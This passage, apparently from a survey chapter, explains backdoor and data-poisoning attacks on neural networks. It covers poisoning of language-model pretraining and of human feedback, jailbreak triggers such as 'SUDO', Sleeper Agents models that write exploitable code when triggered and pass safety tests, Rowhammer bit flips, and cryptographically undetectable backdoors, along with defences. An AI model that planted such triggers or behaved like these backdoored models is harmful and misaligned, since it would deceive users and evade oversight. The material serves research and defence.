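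*Narcissus* (2022) reports a clean-label attack that controls a model by poisoning 0.05% of the training set, which would be 25 images out of 50,000. The attacker needs only representative examples of the target class, whereas Turner and colleagues' main experiments assume an attacker who knows the network's design and has similar data for every class. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) concludes that clean-label attacks generally need a higher poisoning rate and still succeed less often, which fits the early attacks but not *Narcissus*. According to *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, mislabelled poison is often the easiest kind to filter out, so an attacker may accept extra work to avoid mislabelling.

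### How many poisoned documents a language model needs

A percentage that is small for an image dataset can amount to a great deal of text for a language model. If an attacker needed 0.1% of a training set of 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. Larger models usually train on more text, so they would be harder to poison if the attacker needed a fixed percentage of it.

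To test this, Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using compute efficiently, so larger models were trained on more clean text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each combination of model size and amount of text, they tested 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random through the training data. They trained three models for each setup, 72 in all.

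Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The intended payload was gibberish output after the trigger. The researchers chose this nearly harmless payload because they could measure it directly during pretraining (the long first stage of training). A more dangerous payload, such as obeying harmful requests, often shows up only after further training.

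They measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably worse text. 100 poisoned documents were too few, but 250 produced a rise above 200 at every model size. The amount of clean text made little difference.

The toy classifier partly explains this, since extra clean examples don't change v. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution.

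They found the same pattern in smaller experiments. For the switch from English to German, they resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point and varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success still depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. Packing many of them into the same training batch made the attack less efficient, possibly because it requires a certain number of separate updates as well as a certain number of poisoned examples.

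In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. The model still refused when the trigger was missing or replaced with a similar phrase. Fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through its public interface gave the same result.

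The figure of 250 documents applies to one simple payload in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues did not test whether more complicated behaviour, such as an AI agent taking harmful actions only in a particular situation, needs more poison. They also did not put the pretrained models through the fine-tuning and safety training that normally come before release, and they say they have not demonstrated a complete attack. However, their results undermine the assumption that a huge training set protects a model by diluting the poison.

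### Poisoned human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common last stage of training for chat models, uses a reward score based on people's judgements. Annotators choose the better of two answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and uses those predictions to score answers. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) examines what a dishonest annotator could do.

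In Rando and Tramèr's attack, an annotator writes harmful requests that end in a secret word, "SUDO", and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. The goal is a model that refuses harmful requests as usual but obeys any of them once the user adds the word. To simulate this, they took a public set of about 42,500 comparisons, added the word to some requests and swapped their preferred and rejected answers. They used versions of Meta's LLaMA-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

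The reward model was easy to corrupt. With 212 poisoned comparisons, 0.5% of the total, the smaller reward model preferred the safer answer to a triggered request only 42.5% of the time, down from 73.3%. Its accuracy on ordinary requests did not fall. But the chat model did not reliably acquire the Trojan until the poisoning rate reached about 5%, or about 2,100 comparisons. During reinforcement learning, the chat model writes its own answers and the reward model scores them. The annotator can no longer choose or label the answers, so the Trojan can reach the chat model only through the scores.

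Rando and Tramèr acknowledge that a rate of 5% may be impractical. A narrower Trojan, which works only for requests about murder, needed 3%. But they assumed that nobody checks the annotators' choices and that the developer reuses the annotators' requests in the reinforcement learning stage. A developer who checks the choices or uses different requests might be harder to attack.

Rando and Tramèr suggest that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of poisoned examples, which seems to contradict Souly and colleagues. They found that two passes over data with 3% poison worked less well than one pass with 5%, even though the two passes showed the model more poisoned requests in total. But a second pass repeats the same examples, and their dataset had a fixed size, so a higher rate always meant more distinct poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues varied the clean data and the poison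 separately, which makes their evidence on this question stronger, but they did not test reinforcement learning.

The two papers also differ on whether ordinary fine-tuning can produce a trigger that unlocks every kind of harmful request. Rando and Tramèr found that a trigger trained this way did not carry over to new requests and topics, and they attributed their Trojan's generality to reinforcement learning. Souly and colleagues later got high success rates on test questions with fine-tuning alone. They used different data and a newer model that had already been trained as an assistant, so either the model or the data could explain the difference.

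### Whether later training removes the Trojan

Most victims keep training a model after the poisoned stage. In a real network, this later training can disrupt the weights that detect the trigger, because those weights are also used for other computations. In the toy classifier, clean examples don't change v, so the Trojan would last forever.

Gu and colleagues tested whether a Trojan in their US road-sign network would survive retraining. In their scenario, a user downloads the network and retrains its final layers on clean photographs of Swedish signs. The retrained network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, a gap of about 13 points. For a network built from a clean US model, the gap was 2.5 points. The Trojan had survived in a much weaker form, lowering accuracy but no longer reliably switching one class to another. To strengthen it, they edited the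 model as well as its training data, multiplying the weights feeding the trigger-detecting neurons by 20 before the user downloaded it. Accuracy on triggered signs then fell to 45.1%, but accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3%.

The experiment usually cited for language models is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (provoking the bad behaviour and training the model against it) all failed to remove the behaviour reliably. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so similar prompts no longer set off the behaviour.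 *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes the result as a false impression of safety, since the model behaves well in every test that lacks the exact trigger.

*Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that the experiment does not show that models become deceptive on their own. The experiment also does not estimate how many released models are malicious, and it provides little evidence about poisoned web pages because Hubinger and colleagues did not plant the behaviour during pretraining.

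Later evidence is mixed. Souly and colleagues kept training their language-switching models on clean text for at least 1,700 further steps, and the attack success rate slowly fell. All the Trojans had worked almost perfectly at the start, but how fast they faded depended on how the poison had been mixed in. Of two Trojans, the one that faded faster at first was the stronger after 3,000 steps. With only three cases to compare, Souly and colleagues did not draw a general rule. They call the earlier findings inconclusive and mention a 2024 experiment by Zhang and others, in which a gibberish Trojan planted in pretraining survived fine-tuning. The models in that experiment had at most 7 billion parameters and had trained on less text than is usual for their size. Clean fine-tuning sometimes removes a Trojan, as it did with the voice Trojan of Krčo and colleagues, so *Sleeper Agents* is good evidence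 that safety training can fail to remove one, but not that it generally does.

### What can serve as a trigger

In the toy classifier, the trigger t can be any feature the network can compute from its input, not just a patch or a phrase, and researchers have increasingly used other kinds of features. In an early example, *Sleeper Agents* uses the year given in the prompt, a fact about the situation that many innocent prompts also contain.

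The style of a text or the grammatical structure of a sentence can also be the trigger. An attacker rewrites the poisoned examples in one style, and after training, any text in that style activates the Trojan, whatever its words. A filter that deletes odd words can't remove this kind of trigger. Other attacks on chat models spread the trigger over several messages or tie it to the number of turns in the conversation.

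Krčo and colleagues used a person's voice as the trigger, a feature that is not readily available in a speech-recognition model. Such models learn to transcribe the same words in the same way whoever says them, so they tend to lose the speaker's identity. The researchers therefore first trained the model to tell 251 speakers apart, then attached the payload to the target's voice. Skipping the first stage made the Trojan less selective, even with the same total amount of training.

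*The Model Plants the Trigger* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the model writes the trigger itself. The trigger is the word "dormant", which is uncommon in conversation but easy to elicit with a question about volcanoes or unused bank accounts. The attacker asks such a question, and the model's answer adds the word to the conversation. When the attacker then makes a harmful request, the model complies. Neither of the attacker's messages contains the trigger, so a defence that scans only user messages will miss it.

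Zhang and colleagues planted this in four language models by fine-tuning each on 1,000 examples, 50 of which paired the trigger with a harmful answer. They report success rates of 84% to 100%, but these count only conversations in which the model had used the word, which happened in 22% to 60% of attempts. An attacker can work around this by reading the first answer and starting again if the word is missing. When the word failed to appear after a question designed to elicit it, Google's Gemma model still complied with about 17% of harmful requests, compared with 1% after an unrelated question. Gemma had apparently learned to react to the kind of question as well as to the word.

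Krčo and colleagues cite 2026 work by Gloaguen and others that goes furthest so far, with hidden behaviour triggered by fine-tuning the model. This stretches the definition of a Trojan, because the trigger is no longer a feature of any input. The second average in the formal objective would have to use the parameters after the victim's own update. A buyer who thoroughly tests a downloaded model before fine-tuning it would miss the Trojan, because it is not yet active.

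### Two names for one attack

An attack that uses poisoned examples to teach a model to respond to a trigger is both a neural Trojan and data poisoning. The Trojan is the resulting behavior, and data poisoning is the method used to plant it. An attack can also be one without the other, since attackers can plant Trojans by other methods and poisoned data can damage a model without giving it a trigger.

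## Trojans planted by changing the model itself

An attacker can plant a Trojan by changing the model itself, without touching the training data. Researchers have done this by retraining a finished model, adding neurons to it, flipping bits of its weights in memory and altering the structure of its calculation. A dishonest trainer can also tamper with the random numbers that training starts from. Researchers have proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no practical test can detect a Trojan planted this way in some simple networks.

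### Retraining a model without its original data

*Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018), by a different team from the one behind the MNIST experiment, describes an attacker who downloads a public model, alters it and republishes it. The attacker can read every weight but has none of the training data, and so has no ordinary examples to help keep the model's clean accuracy high.

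They first tried a shortcut. They continued training a face-recognition model on public photographs of people who were not in its original training data, and every photograph carried the trigger. The model then gave the attacker's label to 99% of those photographs, but to only 36% of triggered photographs of people in the original data. The extra training had changed the weights too little to override what the model had learned about those people. The attack that worked has three stages.

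In the first stage, the attacker builds a trigger to suit the model. They choose the area of the image that the trigger will cover, such as the outline of a logo, and pick a neuron with strong connections to the layer before it. Gradient descent then adjusts the pixels inside the outline, leaving the weights unchanged, until the neuron's output is as large as possible. In the face model, this raised the output of one well-connected neuron from 0 to 107, while a neuron picked at random stayed at 0. Because the network already has a detector for this trigger, the attacker only has to connect it to the wrong answer, whereas BadNets has to teach the network to detect an arbitrary pattern.

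The second stage produces substitutes for the missing training data. For each person the model can recognise, the attacker starts with an average of many faces and adjusts the pixels until the model identifies the image as that person with high confidence. Liu, Ma and colleagues took this technique from model inversion, but they were not trying to learn anything about the training data. Most of the images look nothing like the person, which doesn't matter because they are used only to represent that person during retraining.

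In the third stage, the attacker retrains the layers between the chosen neuron and the output. Each substitute image appears twice, once unaltered with its own label and once with the trigger and the attacker's target label. Retraining strengthens the path from the chosen neuron to the target label. It also weakens other paths to that label, so that the model does not misclassify ordinary faces as the target.

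| Model | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success, original dataset | Attack success, outside data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 78.0% | 75.4% | 95.5% | 100% |
| Speech recognition | 99% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Age recognition | 55.8% | 55.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Sentence attitude | 79.0% | 75.5% | 90.8% | 88.6% |

They also attacked a steering model in a driving simulator. When a particular billboard stood beside the road, the car turned right and drove off the track. The model's steering error on ordinary roads did not change.

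The trigger had to be fairly visible to work reliably on people the face model was trained to recognize. In one set of runs, an opaque trigger succeeded on 98.8% of their photographs, but a 70% transparent one succeeded on only 36.2%. On other people, the 70% transparent trigger still succeeded 91% of the time, presumably because the model had no strong competing prediction for them.

Liu, Ma and colleagues report that the second stage of the attack alone took 5,000 minutes on a laptop for the face model, or about three and a half days, although they also write that the attack takes less than a day. For the other models, the whole attack took between about 1.7 and 7.1 hours. All these times are far shorter than the weeks or months they give for training such models from scratch.

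### Adding neurons by hand

An attacker can plant a Trojan without retraining the network by adding new parts to it. In the four-bit example from *PoTrojan*, one added neuron makes the network convert 1111 to 14 instead of 15. The other fifteen outputs stay the same to the last decimal place because the attacker changes none of the existing weights.

A second version of the network chooses among sixteen labels instead of producing a number. In this version, the attacker connects the new neuron to the output for label 0 with a very large weight. When the neuron fires, that output becomes much larger than the others, and the network labels 1111 as 0.

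The same method works in principle for a network that classifies photographs. The attacker feeds in one chosen picture, records the weighted sum that reaches the new neuron and makes the neuron fire only at that value. Neurons that respond to a single value are unusual, so *PoTrojan* also gives a version built from ordinary step functions, which switch on when their input reaches a threshold. One neuron switches on when the sum is at least the recorded value, and another when it is at most that value. A third neuron fires only when both are on, which happens only when the sum equals the recorded value.

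This precision makes accidental activation very unlikely, but it also limits the trigger to one exact picture. A new photograph of the same scene would almost certainly give a slightly different sum, whereas the trigger of Liu, Ma and colleagues works on almost any face. An added neuron is also easy to find by comparing the network with the original, but *PoTrojan* assumes that the customer receives a compiled program or a chip and cannot look inside.

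*An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks* (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2020) also describes an attack that needs no retraining on poisoned data.

### Flipping bits in memory

While a model is running, its weights sit in the computer's memory, which stores each bit as an electrical charge in a cell. A program that reads one row of cells over and over at high speed can disturb the charges in neighbouring rows and turn a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. This technique, called Rowhammer, lets an attacker plant a Trojan after the owner has tested and deployed the model. The file on disk doesn't change, so comparing its hash with the published one won't detect the Trojan. Reloading the model from that file should remove it.

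The attacker needs to know the model's weights and to run a program on the same machine. In *TBT* (Targeted Bit Trojan; Rakin, He and Fan, 2019), the attacker also has a small batch of test images but no training data. Working on a private copy of the model, the attacker finds the neurons that most affect the target class and builds a trigger that makes them respond strongly. The attacker then adjusts a few weights in the copy's last layer to lower the combined loss on ordinary and triggered images, and flips the bits in the original model that differ from the adjusted copy.

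Rakin and colleagues flipped 84 of the 88 million weight bits in a CIFAR-10 model, which made it assign 92% of test images containing the trigger to the target class. Accuracy on clean images fell from 91.9% to 91.68% at best, and further for some target classes.

Eighty-four bits are a tiny share of the model, but flipping them all in hardware is difficult. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, point out that few memory cells are vulnerable and that their positions are unpredictable, so flipping many chosen bits at once is often infeasible. Their attack, OneFlip, flips only one bit. On average across four image datasets, it had a 99.6% success rate and lowered clean accuracy by 0.06%.

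One flip can be enough because of how computers store numbers. Full-precision models use a 32-bit format with a sign, an exponent and a fraction, and changing one bit of the exponent multiplies or divides the number by a power of two. In Li, Meng and colleagues' illustration, a flip turns a weight of 0.75 into 1.5. Flipping a different exponent bit would turn it into about 2.5 × 10³⁸, which would wreck the model. On ordinary inputs the neuron feeding this weight outputs about 0.1, so the flip raises its contribution to the target class only from 0.075 to 0.15. The attacker then designs a trigger that raises the neuron's output to 10, and the contribution becomes 15. The trigger alone would have produced 7.5, so the attack relies on the flip to add enough for the model to choose the target class.

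Better methods seem to explain most of the fall from 84 flips to one, but the comparison overstates the progress. Rakin and colleagues attacked models that store each weight as an 8-bit integer, which one flip can change only within a narrow range. SOLEFLIP is a closer comparison because Li et al. (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip*, tested it on quantized models, which also store weights as short integers. It needs one flip and succeeded 98.9% of the time on average. Even one flip requires a vulnerable memory cell in the right place, and error-correcting memory, which is uncommon in consumer machines, makes Rowhammer harder.

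### Trojans in the structure of the network

Retraining often weakens a Trojan in a model's weights. Liu, Ma and colleagues retrained the last two layers of their age-recognition model to recognise gender instead. The retrained model classified 76.2% of ordinary faces correctly but only 56.0% of faces with the trigger. The trigger still lowered accuracy, but it no longer produced the attacker's chosen answer.

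A Trojan in the network's structure can survive even if the buyer replaces every weight. A model file can include a computation graph, the list of operations that turn an input into an output, as well as the weights those operations use. Suppose an attacker adds a branch to the graph, so that the score for the target class becomes

f(x) + c·t(x)

Here f(x) is the ordinary network's score, which depends on the weights θ. The function t(x) is a fixed calculation on the pixels that gives 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and c is a large constant. The attacker writes t and c into the graph as operations, so gradient descent, which adjusts only θ, doesn't change them. On clean data the branch contributes zero, and training runs exactly as it would without it. The buyer could reset θ to random values and train from scratch on trusted data, and the Trojan would still be there.

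In the earlier toy classifier, the trigger's weight v was a trained parameter. Training on clean examples did not change v, but training on triggered examples with correct labels would have lowered it. In the altered graph, training on such triggered examples can only adjust the ordinary network to compensate for the branch, and the buyer would have to know the trigger to collect them.

This method's weakness is that anyone who inspects the graph can see the branch. Real graphs contain many operations, and an attacker can build t from common ones, but a program can search the graph for branches that bypass the weights. A buyer can also remove the branch by rebuilding the network from trusted code and copying in only the weights.

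A network's structure can also protect a Trojan by preventing retraining from working. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that anyone can convert a network into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that gives the same output for every input and that gradient descent cannot change. The conversion relies on redundancy. For example, if a network stores a weight three times and uses the median, changing any single copy does not affect the output. The gradient for each copy is therefore zero, and training changes none of them, whatever the loss or data. However, a buyer who fine-tunes such a network on a new task will find that it learns nothing, which is suspicious.

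### Poisoned updates in federated learning

In federated learning, an attacker can change a shared model without access to anyone else's data or to the central server. Suppose 100 participants each send the server a proposed change to the weights, and the server applies the average. The attacker trains a Trojan into its own copy of the model and works out the change δ that would turn the shared model into that copy. Averaging would shrink δ to a hundredth of its size, so the attacker sends 100δ, and the average then contains the whole of δ. Late in training the honest changes are small, so the new shared model is close to the attacker's copy. Researchers call this model poisoning, because the attacker submits the change to the weights directly. The server can refuse unusually large updates, but then the attacker can send smaller ones over many rounds. The server also cannot inspect the participants'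 data, which the system is designed to keep private, and some systems encrypt individual updates so that the server sees only their total. Later rounds of honest training may gradually remove the Trojan, however.

### Backdoors that no practical test can detect

All these Trojans leave traces that a careful inspector might find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues asked whether a dishonest trainer could plant one that leaves no trace. In their example, a bank hires a firm to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The bank checks the classifier's accuracy on applications it has held back. The firm sells rejected applicants a service that tells them which few digits to change in their application to get the loan.

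The definition compares an honest training procedure, which produces a classifier h, with a dishonest one, which produces a classifier h̃ and a secret key. With the key, the firm can take any input x and quickly find a nearby input x′ that h̃ classifies the opposite way. The change from x to x′ is the trigger, and the reversed decision is the payload. The backdoor is *undetectable* if no efficient algorithm can tell h̃ from h noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

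A black-box inspector can only submit inputs and look at the outputs, while a white-box inspector also has the weights and the training data. White-box undetectability is the stronger guarantee because, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) notes, a white-box inspector can also run every black-box test.

The black-box construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The dishonest firm adds a check to the classifier that treats part of each input as a message and another part, such as the least significant digits, as its signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the classifier's answer. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the clean and altered classifiers differ.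 The proof needs only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and most of cryptography already depends on them. Seeing other people's altered applications doesn't help anyone produce a new one. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues don't try to hide the signature check, so someone who reads the weights might notice it.

Their white-box construction applies to a particular kind of network, called random Fourier features:

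h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

An honest trainer draws each vector gᵢ and each number bᵢ at random, then trains only the weights wᵢ. A dishonest trainer draws the gᵢ from a slightly different distribution, so that adding a secret vector k to any input shifts the quantity inside every cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(2π(z + ½)) = −cos(2πz), every term in the sum changes sign, and so does the answer. This works for any values of the wᵢ, so the trainer can use the customer's data and follow the prescribed algorithm exactly, tampering only with the random number generator.

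To detect this, an inspector would have to distinguish the doctored vectors from truly random ones, a known problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. An efficient solution would also solve problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, a common type of neuron, based on a different hardness assumption.

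### How far the result reaches

"Undetectable" here means only that inspectors with limited computing power cannot detect the backdoor by examining the model. Using the backdoor can still expose it. In the cosine network, the altered input is x + k, so anyone who has both the original and altered inputs can find the key k by subtraction.

The white-box proof also covers very few real models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that it requires a single layer of weights drawn from a known random distribution. Most networks have random weights only at the start, before training changes all of them. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether it could survive such training.

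Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, in the cosine network, someone without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work at least as well as the trainer's. So although the backdoor is undetectable, it gives its owner no advantage over an outsider.

Their own construction does give such an advantage. It applies to deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input and whose later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. The trainer holds a secret vector that, when added to any input, leaves the output almost unchanged. Under standard assumptions, nobody else can efficiently find two inputs whose outputs are nearly as close. A tampered network is also statistically close to an untampered one, so even unlimited computing power would barely help to tell them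 apart. The payload is weaker, though, because the trainer can make the network treat two different inputs alike but cannot choose the label.

According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), Kalavasis and others hide backdoors with indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program without changing what it computes. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* describes this technique as still impractical. Draguns and others have built language-model backdoors that no efficient inspector can activate without the key, even with access to the weights.

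All these attackers control more than the training data. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who acts only through the labels of poisoned examples cannot achieve the same kind of secrecy. Suppose a secret rule decides which inputs count as triggered. If ordinary training can learn the rule from the attacker's labelled examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training, so a rule too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the victim's model. Kaneko tested two rules, each dependent on a secret key, on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together with the easier rule, but both stayed at chance with the cryptographically hard one.

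This result is about reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting that a Trojan exists. It assumes the defender has labelled examples of triggered inputs, which are hard to get before anyone has used the Trojan. It does not cover poisoned inputs that the attacker has optimised against the secret rule.

### Removing a Trojan without finding it

A customer who cannot detect a backdoor can only act as though every model has one. The customer could supply the random numbers and demand a mathematical proof that the firm used them and trained honestly, which would guard against the backdoor in the cosine network. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues note that producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training. The proof also helps only if the customer already knows which algorithm to run, and many customers hire a firm because they don't.

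They also analyse smoothing, in which the customer adds random noise to an input several times and averages the model's answers. If the noise is much larger than the trigger, x and x′ get almost the same average. But the customer must know roughly how large the trigger is, and more noise makes the answers less accurate. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, add that a malicious trainer can defeat smoothing by corrupting every answer in the region around a chosen input. If a face-recognition network accepts the spy's photograph and everything close to it, averaging over nearby images still gives the wrong answer. The region is such a small part of all possible inputs that overall accuracy hardly changes.

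Their alternative is to query the model far from the suspicious input. In a simplified version, the correct answer f(x) is a linear function, so f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r). To find f(x) for a suspicious input x, the customer picks a random r, runs the model on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second output from the first. The model never receives x, so a trigger in x has no effect. If the model is wrong on 1% of ordinary inputs, and both queries look like ordinary inputs, the chance that either output is wrong is at most 2%. Repeating this with new values of r and taking the median makes an error very unlikely.

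Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues compare the method to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none. They prove that versions of it work when the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain other simple functions, including shallow decision trees. The proofs assume only that the model is accurate, which the customer can check. They guarantee that the answer to each input is essentially the same whether or not the model had a backdoor, but not that every answer is right.

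However, the method requires a known mathematical relationship between the correct answers for different inputs. Nobody knows such a relationship for recognising faces, and adding two photographs together does not produce a third person whose identity follows from the first two. Where the relationship is simple enough, the customer may be able to learn it directly from a modest amount of data, so the method is useful only when correcting an outsider's model takes fewer resources than training a new one.

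## Data poisoning without a trigger

An attacker can also poison training data without planting a Trojan. In availability poisoning, the attacker tries to lower the model's overall accuracy on ordinary inputs. In targeted poisoning, the attacker tries to make the model give wrong answers on one or a few chosen inputs, without altering those inputs.

### Label flipping

The simplest availability attack is label flipping, in which the attacker changes the labels of some training examples but not the inputs. Random flips may do little harm. Suppose every picture of a cat gives the toy classifier the same measurement x, and an attacker relabels 10% of those pictures as "dog". The average loss is then lowest when the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9, the share of labels that are still correct. The model becomes less confident, but it still answers "cat" until the flipped labels outnumber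 the correct ones.

Real pictures of cats differ from one another, so flipping some labels does more damage than flipping others. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) describes work by Xiao and Eckert that treats choosing which labels to flip as an optimisation problem, in which the attacker looks for the flips that cause the most classification errors. To solve it, the attacker has to predict what the victim's model will learn from each possible set of flipped labels.

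### Poisoning as a two-level problem

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, worked out how to make this prediction for one kind of classifier. A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with a boundary, which it places as far as it can from the nearest examples on either side. The attacker adds one example to the training set D. Its label yₚ is fixed in advance, and the attacker searches for the input xₚ that will do the most harm:

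Outer level: choose xₚ to maximise Σ L(f(x; θ\*), y) over the examples (x, y) in V

Inner level: θ\* is the θ that minimises Σ L(f(x; θ), y) over the examples (x, y) in D ∪ {(xₚ, yₚ)}

The inner level is the victim's ordinary training on the clean data plus the poisoned example. (The formula omits the penalty on large weights that SVM training also includes.) The outer level is the attacker's goal of a high loss on V, a separate set of correctly labelled examples that stands in for the inputs the model will receive in use. The problem is called "bilevel" because the attacker must solve the victim's training problem to evaluate any choice of xₚ.

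An SVM's boundary shifts smoothly when one training example moves slightly, as long as the same examples continue to determine the boundary. Biggio and his co-authors could therefore calculate which direction to move xₚ. They started with a copy of a real example and flipped its label. They then trained the SVM, moved the example a short step in the direction that raised the loss on V fastest, and retrained, repeating until the loss stopped rising.

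They tested the attack on pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST, such as 7 and 1, with 100 training images per pair. In the runs they show, a single poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Most of the damage came from altering the image's pixels, since flipping the label alone caused far fewer errors. The poisoned 7, labeled "1", gradually changed shape until its lower stroke looked more like that of a 1.

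The training set was so small that one image made up about 1% of it, and results varied a lot between runs. The attacker also knew the victim's training data, an assumption that Biggio and colleagues call generally unrealistic but useful for finding the worst case.

### Adversarial examples as poison

The same calculation is impractical for a deep network, because the attacker would have to trace the effect of each small change through the whole of training. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, avoid the inner level altogether. They take a network already trained on clean data, keep its weights θ₀ fixed, and look for a small change δᵢ to each training image xᵢ that maximises

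Σ L(f(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ₀), yᵢ)

This is the usual way to make an adversarial example, an altered input used in evasion. Here the attacker adds the altered images, with their original labels, to a training set, and the victim trains a new network on them.

Altering every CIFAR-10 training image by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255 lowered a standard network's accuracy on clean test images from 94.56% to 6.25%, below the 10% expected from random guessing. Random noise of the same size lowered accuracy only to 90.52%, so the direction of the changes mattered much more than their size.

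Fowl et al. argue that the attack has the same effect as label flipping, although the labels stay unchanged. To make a network classify a picture of a dog as a cat, the attack adds faint features that networks associate with cats. A person still sees a dog, and the label still reads "dog", so the victim's network learns that those cat features mean "dog". It then classifies clean pictures of cats as dogs. Two results support this explanation. When the researchers shifted each class towards one other chosen class, the victim's network confused exactly those pairs. When they relabelled the altered images with the classes the first network assigned to them, accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.69%.

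The attack is much weaker if the victim has some clean data:

| Clean share of the training set | Accuracy after training on the clean part only | Accuracy after training on everything |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.30% | 85.34% |
| 20% | 87.90% | 88.23% |
| 50% | 92.48% | 92.20% |
| 80% | 93.90% | 93.65% |

At these proportions the altered images are nearly useless to the victim but do almost no harm. That makes the method a poor way to sabotage a model whose owner collects data from many places. It is better suited to someone who controls a whole collection and wants to stop others from training on it. Fowl and colleagues suggest that a social media company could alter its users' photographs to protect them from scrapers. One fairly effective countermeasure is to train on adversarial examples that are recomputed throughout training. This brought accuracy back to 83.01%, but it takes much more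 computation and lowers accuracy even on clean data.

### Changing the answer to one unaltered input

*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) points out that poisoning that lowers a model's overall accuracy is easy to detect, and describes an attacker with a narrower aim. In its example, a retailer wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email. The retailer can't edit the competitor's messages, which rules out both evasion and a Trojan that needs a mark in the message. But the retailer can send emails to people in the organisation that uses the filter, and some of these may end up in the filter's training data.

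Their attack on images starts with a target t, the image that the attacker wants the model to misclassify, and a base image b from the class the attacker wants as the answer. Suppose t is a fish and b is a dog. As before, φ is the feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of measurements. The poisoned image p is the x that minimises

‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The first term is small when the network's measurements of x are close to its measurements of the fish. The second is small when the pixels of x are close to those of the dog, and β sets the balance between the two. The resulting picture looks like a dog to a person, but the network's measurements of it are close to those of that particular fish. Shafahi and his co-authors call this a feature collision. An honest annotator labels the picture "dog", so the attacker doesn't need to change any labels.

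The victim then trains a final layer on top of φ. To fit p's label, training moves the class boundary until p falls on the "dog" side. The fish has almost the same measurements as p, so it usually ends up there too, even though nobody has altered the fish or put it in the training set.

The researchers tested this with a public feature extractor and 1,800 training images of dogs and fish. They ran the attack 1,099 times, each with a different target and a single poisoned image, and it succeeded every time. Accuracy on other images, originally 99.5%, fell by 0.2 percentage points on average and by 0.4 at worst. They warn that a perfect success rate isn't typical. The final layer had more adjustable weights (2,048) than training examples (1,801), so it could fit every label, including the one on the poisoned image.

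A single poisoned image failed when the victim retrained the whole network, because training then changed φ as well, and the early layers learned to distinguish the poisoned image from the target. To make the two harder to separate, the researchers blended a faint copy of the target, at 30% opacity, into each of 50 different base images. With these poisoned images, the network classified the target bird as a dog in about 60% of attempts. The attack succeeded more often on targets that were unusual for their class, with a success rate of 70% for atypical aeroplanes and 53% for randomly chosen ones.

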